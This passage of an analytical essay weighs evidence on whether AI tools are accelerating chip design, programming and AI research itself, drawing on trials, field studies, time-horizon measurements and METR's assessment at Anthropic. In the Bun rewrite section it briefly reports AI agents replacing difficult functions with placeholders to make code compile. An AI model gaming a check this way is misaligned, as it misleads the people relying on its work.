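From the late 1980s, logic synthesis removed another layer of detail from chip designers' work. They had been drawing circuits gate by gate, a gate being a few transistors that perform one logical operation. With synthesis, they describe in text what the chip should do in each tick of its clock, such as adding two numbers and storing the result. A program turns this into logical operations, simplifies them and chooses suitable gates from a library. It then checks whether signals will arrive in time and tries other arrangements if they won't. Another program places the gates and connects them, which no team could do by hand for the billions of transistors on a modern processor.

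In the early 2000s, the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, the chip industry's forecast, estimated the value of design automation. It compared the estimated cost of designing a chip for a handheld organiser using the tools then available with the estimated cost if tools had not improved since about 1990.

| | 2001 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Gates designed per engineer per year | 91,000 | 125,000 |
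| Design cost with current tools | $15 million | $20 million |
| Design cost with the tools of about 1990 | $342 million | $630 million |

By these figures, better tools had cut the cost of design about 23-fold by 2001 and 31-fold by 2003. The design still became a third more expensive in those two years, because the cost of doing the job with the old tools, which reflects the chip's complexity, rose by 84% while engineers became 37% more productive.

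The larger figures are hypothetical, because without better tools a company would have designed a simpler chip for an organiser rather than spend $630 million on one. The Roadmap's contributors also relied on expert judgement to estimate how much each tool helped, and some of them worked for companies that made the tools. Still, the estimates fit Simon's story of the watchmakers. By these estimates, the largest improvement of the 1990s was the reuse of small, ready-made blocks of circuitry around 1997, which more than quadrupled productivity.

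### Where the gains in chip design went

Most of the gain went into more complicated chips. In the 1990s, the industry consortium Sematech estimated that the number of transistors on a chip was growing by 58% a year while designers' productivity grew by 21%. At those rates, a design team would have to grow to 14 times its size in ten years. Companies avoided much of that growth by reusing blocks and filling more of each chip with memory, which is repetitive and easy to lay out. Design costs still rose, and in 2018 the consultancy International Business Strategies estimated that an advanced chip would cost about $540 million to design in the 5-nanometre generation, compared with about $50 million in the 28-nanometre generation of the early 2010s. These estimates include software and are probably high for many products.

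The growing complexity of chips also offsets gains in computer speed. Suppose a new generation of chips has twice as many transistors and computers run twice as fast. If a design program's work grows in proportion to the number of transistors, the program takes as long as before. If it has to compare every part with every other, it does four times the work and takes twice as long. Programmers can find shortcuts that reduce this work.

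Testing a design is even harder to speed up, because the number of situations a chip might have to handle grows much faster than the number of its parts. In a 2024 survey by the Wilson Research Group for the design-software company Siemens EDA, only 14% of projects produced a chip that worked correctly the first time it was manufactured, the lowest share in about twenty years of surveys.

When a chip fails, its designers usually have to correct the design and wait for the factory to make it again. An advanced chip takes about three months to make because machines add and etch thin layers one at a time, and faster design software doesn't shorten these steps. A new factory can cost $20 billion and takes years to build, so the equipment also improves on its own schedule. These fixed delays keep progress steady when better tools would otherwise accelerate it.

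The number of transistors per chip could not have kept growing for four decades without automated design. But the φ of about 0.8 estimated for chips already includes computers' help. So even where tools most directly help to build their successors, the feedback seems not to have been strong enough to accelerate growth by itself.

### Do programming layers arrive faster?

O'Reilly lists the successive ways of programming, from wiring circuits by hand to describing a program in English. The table lists his main steps, plus Hopper's compiler and C, with the date of each one's first working version or public release.

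| Layer | Year | Years since the previous layer |
|---|---|---|
| Programs wired by hand (ENIAC) | 1945 | – |
| Machine code stored in memory | 1948 | 3 |
| Assembly language | 1949 | 1 |
| Hopper's first compiler | 1952 | 3 |
| FORTRAN | 1957 | 5 |
| BASIC, for beginners | 1964 | 7 |
| C | 1972 | 8 |
| Windows, with ready-made code for screens and devices | 1985 | 13 |
| World Wide Web | 1991 | 6 |
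| Rented cloud servers | 2006 | 15 |
| AI coding assistants | 2021 | 15 |

The intervals get longer, from an average of just under four years for the first five to more than eleven for the last five, even though the 1950s had few computers and there are now tens of millions of programmers. But other reasonable lists produce different results.

| What counts as a layer | Years | Intervals |
|---|---|---|
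| A change in what programmers write: wiring, instructions, formulas, English | 1945, 1948, 1957, 2021 | 3, 9, 64 |
| Only the changes that affected most programmers: wiring, FORTRAN, C, Web, cloud, AI | 1945, 1957, 1972, 1991, 2006, 2021 | 12, 15, 19, 15, 15 |
| Ways to avoid managing a server: virtual machines, rented servers, containers, single functions run on request | 1999, 2006, 2013, 2014 | 7, 7, 1 |

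The intervals between entries get much longer in the first list, stay roughly steady in the second, and get shorter in the third. The trend in the third may not have continued, since its last entry dates from 2014, more than ten years ago. Anyone who believes in acceleration could add several short intervals to the end of any list by splitting AI assistants into code completion, chat and agents, but it is too early to know which of those will look like separate layers in thirty years. Dozens of minor programming systems from the 1950s, most of them now forgotten, would have shortened the early intervals in the same way.

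Measuring the intervals between layers also gives every layer equal weight. If each new layer saved ten times as much work as the one before, programming could accelerate even while layers arrived less often. The studies of languages suggest that later layers saved less than earlier ones, but they cover only part of the history. Timing programmers on the same task with each new set of tools, as Prechelt did across languages, would be more informative.

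Timing a fixed task would still not show how people use the time they save. In O'Reilly's example, a single frame of a current superhero film may take as long to render as the whole of Pixar's first feature did, because studios have used far faster computers to make fur, water and clouds more realistic. Timing the original film on today's machines would show an enormous gain in speed, even though the studios' actual work might be no faster.

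## Trials and field studies of AI programming tools

Researchers have tested AI coding assistants much more carefully than anyone tested FORTRAN or C. Their results range from a 19% slowdown to a doubling of output, partly because they studied different kinds of projects at different times and measured different things.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) summarizes early controlled experiments in which programmers with AI help finished small, self-contained tasks 21% to 56% faster. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three early company experiments with 4,867 developers and found that AI code completion raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a statistical uncertainty range of about 6% to 46%.

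### METR's two trials

METR ran a harder test in early 2025, described by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers from mature open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The programmers listed real tasks from their own projects, such as bugs to fix, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

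Tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. A task that took an hour without AI would have taken about 71 minutes with it, while the programmer would have guessed 48. Surveys that ask programmers how much time AI saves them are therefore weak evidence.

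METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, it reported that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

METR considers these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Among those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

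Trials miss the largest gains when programmers leave out the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to an hour each, so it reduces the total from 100 hours to 73. If the programmer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers find no gain.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred some people. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The refusals show how much programmers want to use AI but not how much faster it makes them, because people may prefer a tool that saves effort even if it saves no time, and the first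 group misjudged its own speed.

### One company's attempt to double its output

Field studies avoid the problem of refusals by observing people who use AI in their ordinary work, but researchers must then estimate what would have happened without it. He and colleagues studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The target was measured in merged pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that have been added to the main version of a program, normally after review by colleagues.

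The study, by He and colleagues, covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same. By their main estimate, AI raised output by 46%. Output rose about 12% when developers started using the tools, and the rest of the gain came as they used them more.

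The size of that effect is uncertain. Two alternative methods, which compare each developer only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. These methods may understate the gain because they count the steep rise of early 2026 as an effect of the period rather than of AI, even though almost everyone was using AI more at the time. But productive developers may simply use more AI, which would make the main estimate too high.

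He and colleagues found little sign that engineers had inflated their pull request counts by splitting work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain in pull requests. These checks do not measure how much the additional code was worth.

With AI, output rose by 44% in code repositories started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. This difference may help explain METR's first result, since the programmers in that study worked on mature projects.

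The additional code still needed checking. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while its number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received written comments from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Even so, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author.

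Whether the company saved work or postponed it depends on how well AI reviewers find faults. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but that measure misses faults nobody has noticed yet. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, reports worse results from Faros, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. Among the 22,000 developers in Faros's data, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than productivity.

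The company's spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rose from $42 a month per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April spending came to about $19 per pull request, more than ten times the earlier figure but still little compared with an engineer's pay. The company set no limit on this spending, and most of its repositories were new. For these reasons, He and colleagues consider their results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

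### From lines of code to software people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gain from AI tools from the first lines of code to the finished product, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers from a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

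The table gives the rise in output between 21 and 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version of a program packaged for users. The last column adds up the effects of all three kinds of tool.

| What developers produced | Code completion | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone | With all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
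| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by about 180% and releases by 30%. Much of the drop in gains comes at the top of the table, and part of it may not be a real loss, because AI tools tend to write longer code for the same job. Longer code cannot explain why developers opened 2.5 times as many pull requests but published only 1.3 times as many releases. Between pull request and release, people review and test the changes and decide whether the result is ready for users.

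Demirer and colleagues modelled this pattern by treating each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and human work. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more code is a poor substitute for human work. The estimate is rough, because they fitted the model only to the code-completion figures and call it highly stylised. The agents working alongside developers raised commits and pull requests by more than the model predicted. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that agents now do some of the later work too, and that the gap between code and releases may narrow.

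The headline figures also average percentages across people, which gives occasional programmers as much weight as full-time ones. If one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 6 and another from 40 to 60, the average rise is 125%, but their combined commits rise only 57%. With agents working alongside them, the least active quarter of developers raised their commits by 217% and the most active quarter by 62%. The 180% therefore overstates the growth in total code. The 30% may understate progress in finished software, because a developer can put more into each release instead of publishing more often.

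The gain is smaller still when measured by how much people use the new software. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. Google's app store and the Chrome extension store also received more new releases than in early 2025. But in all three stores, each month's new releases together attracted no more ratings or downloads in their first three months than before. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

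Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps are mostly not reaching users, and that they are not serving small groups with specialized needs either. The second conclusion is too strong, because if the number of new apps doubles while the share rated by at least ten people falls from 21% to 14%, the number of apps with at least ten raters still rises by a third. People also have limited time for new apps, so total use could stay flat even if the apps improved. The data exclude software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the benefit.

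### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Software that other programmers build on matters more to the loop than phone apps do. One example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and that Claude Code depends on. Jarred Sumner wrote its first version in Zig in a year, without AI. Zig programmers have to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and leaks in Bun. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of those mistakes.

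In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using an unreleased Claude model to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun's code into Rust in May 2026. The translation took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of the model working at once, and cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which would make the translation about 33 times as fast in calendar time. However, nobody timed a manual translation for comparison, and Sumner was using his employer's product, since Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025. Backus's caution about developers' own examples applies here too.

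Rewriting Bun in Rust suited automation unusually well. The new program had to behave like the old one, so nobody had to decide what it should do. Bun's tests were written in a third language, so they ran unchanged on the Rust version and made more than a million checks. The Rust compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the agents could correct one after another. The code was already divided into 1,448 files, so many agents could work at once. Two other copies of the model searched each change for faults.

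Sumner still had to supervise. He spent three hours working out translation rules with the model and then watched the agents for most of the 11 days. At first they disrupted one another's work, and when he asked for code that compiled, they replaced some difficult functions with placeholders. The finished translation passed every test but introduced 19 known faults, which the team later corrected.

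Putting the new version of Bun into use took longer than writing it. Claude Code began using it on 17 June, about five weeks after Sumner merged it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own copy of Claude Code, but noted on 19 July that Bun's latest full release was still the old version.

Sumner writes that his team would never have done the translation by hand, so AI made an additional project possible rather than saving a year on a planned one. AI did help improve a tool that AI developers use, since the project made Claude Code start about 10% faster on Linux, but a faster start does little to speed up work on the next model.

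### Deciding, delivering and newer models

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, describe software work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". AI shrinks the middle layer, which is writing the code, but people still decide what to build and why. Delivery, in their account, includes fitting the software into existing systems, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. They argue that better models alone will not overcome the obstacles to automating the first and last layers.

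The Bun translation fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, since almost all the decisions had already been made in the old program and delivery took longer than coding. The company that He and colleagues studied fits it less well, because review is part of delivery and the company handed much of it to AI within months. Managers can let AI approve changes, though the company still has to answer to customers for any faults. Narayanan and Kapoor are also writing mainly about jobs, and programmers could keep their jobs even if new tools took far less time to build.

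One objection to METR's finding of a slowdown is that the models of 2026 are much better than those of early 2025, and the GitHub data support this. Among developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain was fairly steady until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and then rose sharply. Developers who adopted code completion in 2022, when the underlying model did not change, showed no such later rise. Demirer and colleagues therefore attribute the growing gain mainly to better models rather than practice.

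He and colleagues could not separate the effect of better models from that of practice. When they added an imaginary model release in August 2025 to their analysis, it appeared to raise output as much as the real releases did. The distinction matters for acceleration because the benefit of practice levels off once people know a tool well, while developers can keep improving the models.

METR's 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to how fast programmers write code today. This objection applies less to the evidence on review and releases, some of which runs into 2026. By Amdahl's law, better models will help much more if they also take over the human work in those later stages. METR is considering using fixed tasks in its next experiments, which would make it easier to compare generations of models.

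### A higher level or faster growth

Even a perfect trial compares work with and without a tool at one point in time, so it can show that the tool raises output but not that growth is speeding up. To show acceleration, researchers would need a series of trials in which later tools brought larger percentage gains, or equal gains at shorter and shorter intervals.

The GitHub study comes closest to measuring a series of gains from successive tools. Code completion, which spread from 2022, multiplied commits by about 1.4. Agents working alongside developers arrived early in 2025 and multiplied the new total by about 1.8. Agents working alone followed a few months later and multiplied it again by about 1.1. The interval between tools shortened, but the last gain was the smallest. The estimates come from different groups of developers, so they cannot show a trend. Only two estimates cover releases,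 factors of about 1.1 and 1.2. Both are well below the three- to fivefold gain in coding that Brooks's comparisons suggest for the first high-level languages, although those comparisons did not measure the gain in finished products.

Most people who use AI programming tools, like most users of earlier layers, are not building the next layer of tools. A large gain among developers on GitHub may therefore speed the building of that next layer less than a modest gain among the people who develop AI models.

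## Measurements of AI systems building AI systems

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for a self-improving loop. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

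Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much intelligence a machine gains by using its existing intelligence to improve itself. I. J. Good gave a reason to expect each machine to be better than the last, but no reason to expect the gains to stay large. If each gain were half as large as the previous one, the total would never exceed twice the first gain.

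Unlike a compiler, which assists with research, Good's machine does the research itself and so adds to the supply of researchers, as in Patel's argument about labour. If its developers make it twice as efficient, they can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Many cases fall between a compiler and Good's machine. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a self-improving loop can include people, automated tests and data centres, and doesn't require any program to rewrite its own code. It adds that growing use of AI in research is not by itself evidence of such a loop, because the improvements from one cycle must also increase the capacity to make further improvements.

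### Can software sustain the loop by itself?

In a software-only loop, the number of chips and staff stays fixed and all further progress comes from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues find that such a loop accelerates if the product of three effects is above 1:

(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1. To measure capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines the results of many tests on one scale. Doubling the computation used to train a model adds about 4.5 points to its score, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same.

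With a return of 1, research effort has to double each time algorithms become twice as efficient, or growth slows. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if 4.5 points of capability double the research effort, or about 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to sustain the loop, switching to it would have to make all of the company's research about 15% more productive.

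The observed gain seems smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025. Trials at that time found no clear benefit from AI, but Anthropic's staff more recently estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

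This conclusion depends on numbers that nobody knows well. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a study of pretraining, and another estimate puts progress across all stages of training at tenfold a year. The fourfold gain, however, is probably too high, and it applies only to labour. By one estimate, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort only 1.6-fold. The table shows the product of the three effects under each assumption.

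| Assumptions | Strength of the loop (threshold is 1) | Long-run growth compared with no loop |
|---|---|---|
| Main figures, 9% per point | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 1.2 | Keeps accelerating |
| Labour is a third of research effort | 0.19 | 1.2 times |

A loop below the threshold is not self-sustaining, but it could still double a laboratory's pace, as the last column shows. If extra staff or chips improve algorithms by 1%, then at a strength of 0.56 the resulting better AI adds another 0.56%, then 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. Growth would speed up for a while and then settle at 2.3 times its old rate, for as long as staff and chips kept growing as before.

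Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, in a note for METR, call the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the model. They do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Whether computing power limits the loop

AI agents can write the code for an experiment much faster than people can, but the experiment still needs chips. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and that most of the rest went to experiments. If good reasoning cannot replace experiments, a thousand times as many AI researchers would mostly be waiting for the same chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025) used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power to try to measure how easily laboratories can replace one with the other, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

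How much the supply of chips limits AI research depends heavily on how large a useful experiment has to be. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, more efficient algorithms let them run more experiments on the same chips, so the limit weakens as AI systems help build better ones. If they have to test ideas on models close to the size of the largest, the experiments need more computing power with each round of progress.

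Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found evidence for the less favourable case. They estimate that pretraining algorithms have improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models but 2.5-fold for the largest, which means many improvements reach their full effect only with a great deal of computing power. If this dependence were extreme, capability would stop rising soon after computing power stopped growing, however good the algorithms became.

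One reply is that researchers found algorithms suited to large models because they expected to have more and more chips, and that they would have looked for different ones if the supply had been fixed. Past data can't settle this, because computing power has never stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories test it by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

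A software loop could also speed up briefly and then stall because AI helps with only some algorithms. If a program already runs at 50% of a chip's theoretical efficiency, using the chip better can at most double its speed. These speedups are easy to check, so AI may exhaust them early while harder tasks, such as finding a better model architecture, progress at the old pace.

### METR's time horizons

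METR measures the capability of AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the models. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds in half its attempts.

In January 2026, METR calculated that time horizons had doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates, including the one in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, put the doubling time at about four months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the recent doubling time at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, but warned that the change could be an artefact.

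METR's three figures could reflect either continuous acceleration or a single change of pace around the start of 2024, because the periods overlap and those that start earlier include more of the slow growth. Separate, consecutive periods are a better test. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours a year after that. The task length doubled four and a half times in the first year and three times in the second, so the doubling time rose from under three months to four. METR's January table puts Sonnet 3.7 at one hour instead, which makes the doubling time a little over three months in both years. The doubling time did not shrink from the first year to the second on either set of figures, though three models are very few.

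In March 2026, METR corrected an error, and the correction cut recent time horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. Over two years of growth, a cut of that size would lengthen an 89-day doubling time by less than four days.

A bigger problem is that METR's tasks can no longer reliably measure the best models. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 and could say only that its time horizon was at least 16 hours, and it considers longer estimates unreliable. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, used the model's score on another index to estimate a horizon of about 40 hours, though METR's longest task takes 30. He expected a horizon of about six hours for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time, which would be six months of progress in two months. He added that Mythos might be a fluke and that one model barely changes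 the trend.

If progress did speed up in 2026, it did so just as METR's tasks became unable to measure it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly but also becoming harder to measure. METR published their evaluations on 20 November.

### The Epoch index and a proposed test

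The Epoch Capabilities Index is less limited by a maximum score, because Epoch AI can add harder tests as models master the old ones. The best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. A later calculation, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. Each doubling of training computation adds the same number of points, so a straight line on the index corresponds to steady exponential growth. The index therefore shows one rise in the growth rate, followed by a roughly constant rate.

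Spending and ordinary research could explain that rate without any help from AI. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the computation used to train models has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. At an estimated 4.5 points per doubling, the combined 12- to 15-fold growth would add 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than the index has gained. This check is rough, because the 4.5-point estimate comes from the same index. Still, anyone who credits AI with the pace since 2024 needs other evidence.

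David Orban's *Jolting Technologies* (2025) proposes a formal test for acceleration in AI. He hypothesizes that AI capabilities have a positive third derivative, which physicists call a jolt or jerk. A car has a positive jolt when the driver keeps pressing the accelerator further down, so that the car gains speed at an increasing rate. Orban tested methods for detecting this pattern on simulated data and postponed testing real AI systems until researchers have suitable long-run measurements.

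To find a rising growth rate, researchers have to look for an upward bend in the logarithm of a quantity. A jolt (a positive third derivative) in the raw figures is not enough, because steady exponential growth also produces one. If a quantity grows as e^(kt), with *k* constant and positive, its third derivative is k³e^(kt), which is always positive. METR's and Epoch AI's series both bend upward around 2024 on a logarithmic scale, but neither has clearly done so again. With so few models, and random variation in every score, researchers could easily miss a second bend or find one that isn't there.

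### What the developers report

AI companies can observe how their models are built, whereas outside tests measure the finished models. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

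METR (2026) tried to estimate researchers' gain from the growth in code, and one version of the calculation gave 2.3 to 2.7 times. The true figure would be lower if AI writes longer code for the same job, or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, it said the speed-up of its research and development as a whole was "well short of" two times.

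Employees' own estimates are much higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. These figures deserve little weight, because the programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) had earlier criticised a similar Anthropic survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

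Anthropic also asks every new model to speed up the same program, which trains a small AI model, as much as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The comparison between models is fair because the task stayed the same, but the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up of real training.

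Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unproductive path and asked Claude models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the newer Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

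The Anthropic R&D Automation Index is the broadest of these measures. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, it rates each kind of work from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no person involved). At AL4, Claude does most of a task from a brief instruction while someone supervises. The share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, when Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work. None of the work reached AL5. By then, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

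Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Even if the ratings are accurate, the index measures how much of the work AI does, not how fast the work goes. If the 26% of the work that Claude led had taken no time and nothing else had changed, Anthropic would have worked only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic has found that reviewing code became a bottleneck once AI could write it quickly.

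OpenAI said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. By this it meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. More than half of the system's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed someone to intervene. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. The writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

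Naam's reading and the result of Anthropic's training task can both be right, because AI may improve very quickly at tasks with a clear goal and an automatic check, and much more slowly at the rest of research. In its overall assessment that September, Anthropic said it had not found a sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Two months later, METR published the most direct measurement so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks at the company studying internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

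The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this result depends partly on models Anthropic had not released. With public models alone, he writes, someone could still argue that Mythos was a single step up and the pace was otherwise unchanged.

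If METR is right, Anthropic's speedup is a second rise in the growth rate, because METR's baseline is the period after April 2024, when Epoch AI had already found faster progress. Two rises would be the best evidence yet that AI progress is accelerating in the sense used here. However, Epoch AI's finding covers the best models from all companies, while METR's covers only Anthropic's. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when every developer's models are included. One possible reason for the difference is that earlier Claude models scored below their real ability, which would make the later rise look steeper. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

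METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. METR's estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's September finding, although the two sound contradictory.

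Some of the speedup due to AI is itself an effect of spending. Agents run on chips, so a company can get more help from AI by running more agents, without improving the model. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. To find out whether a loop of AI improving AI can sustain itself, researchers would have to hold the number of chips fixed and change only the model. Neither METR nor the companies have published such an experiment.

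Outsiders also can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that a full account could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

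METR lists reasons the estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But the estimate describes the past year, and the pace could rise further as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that judgement because it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

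A loop below the threshold could still produce a doubled pace, since the main figures of Cunningham and colleagues allow growth to settle at 2.3 times its old rate. A doubled pace is also faster than most forecasters expected. In August 2025, METR asked about a larger change, a tripling of the growth rate of effective computing power by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) gave it 8%.

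### Limits set by supply and by decision

A loop below the threshold still depends on growth in chips, staff and money. The world's stock of AI computing power has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. Anthropic names chip factories, electricity grids and the connections between chips as possible limits on further growth. Local opposition is another possible limit, and in the United States it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

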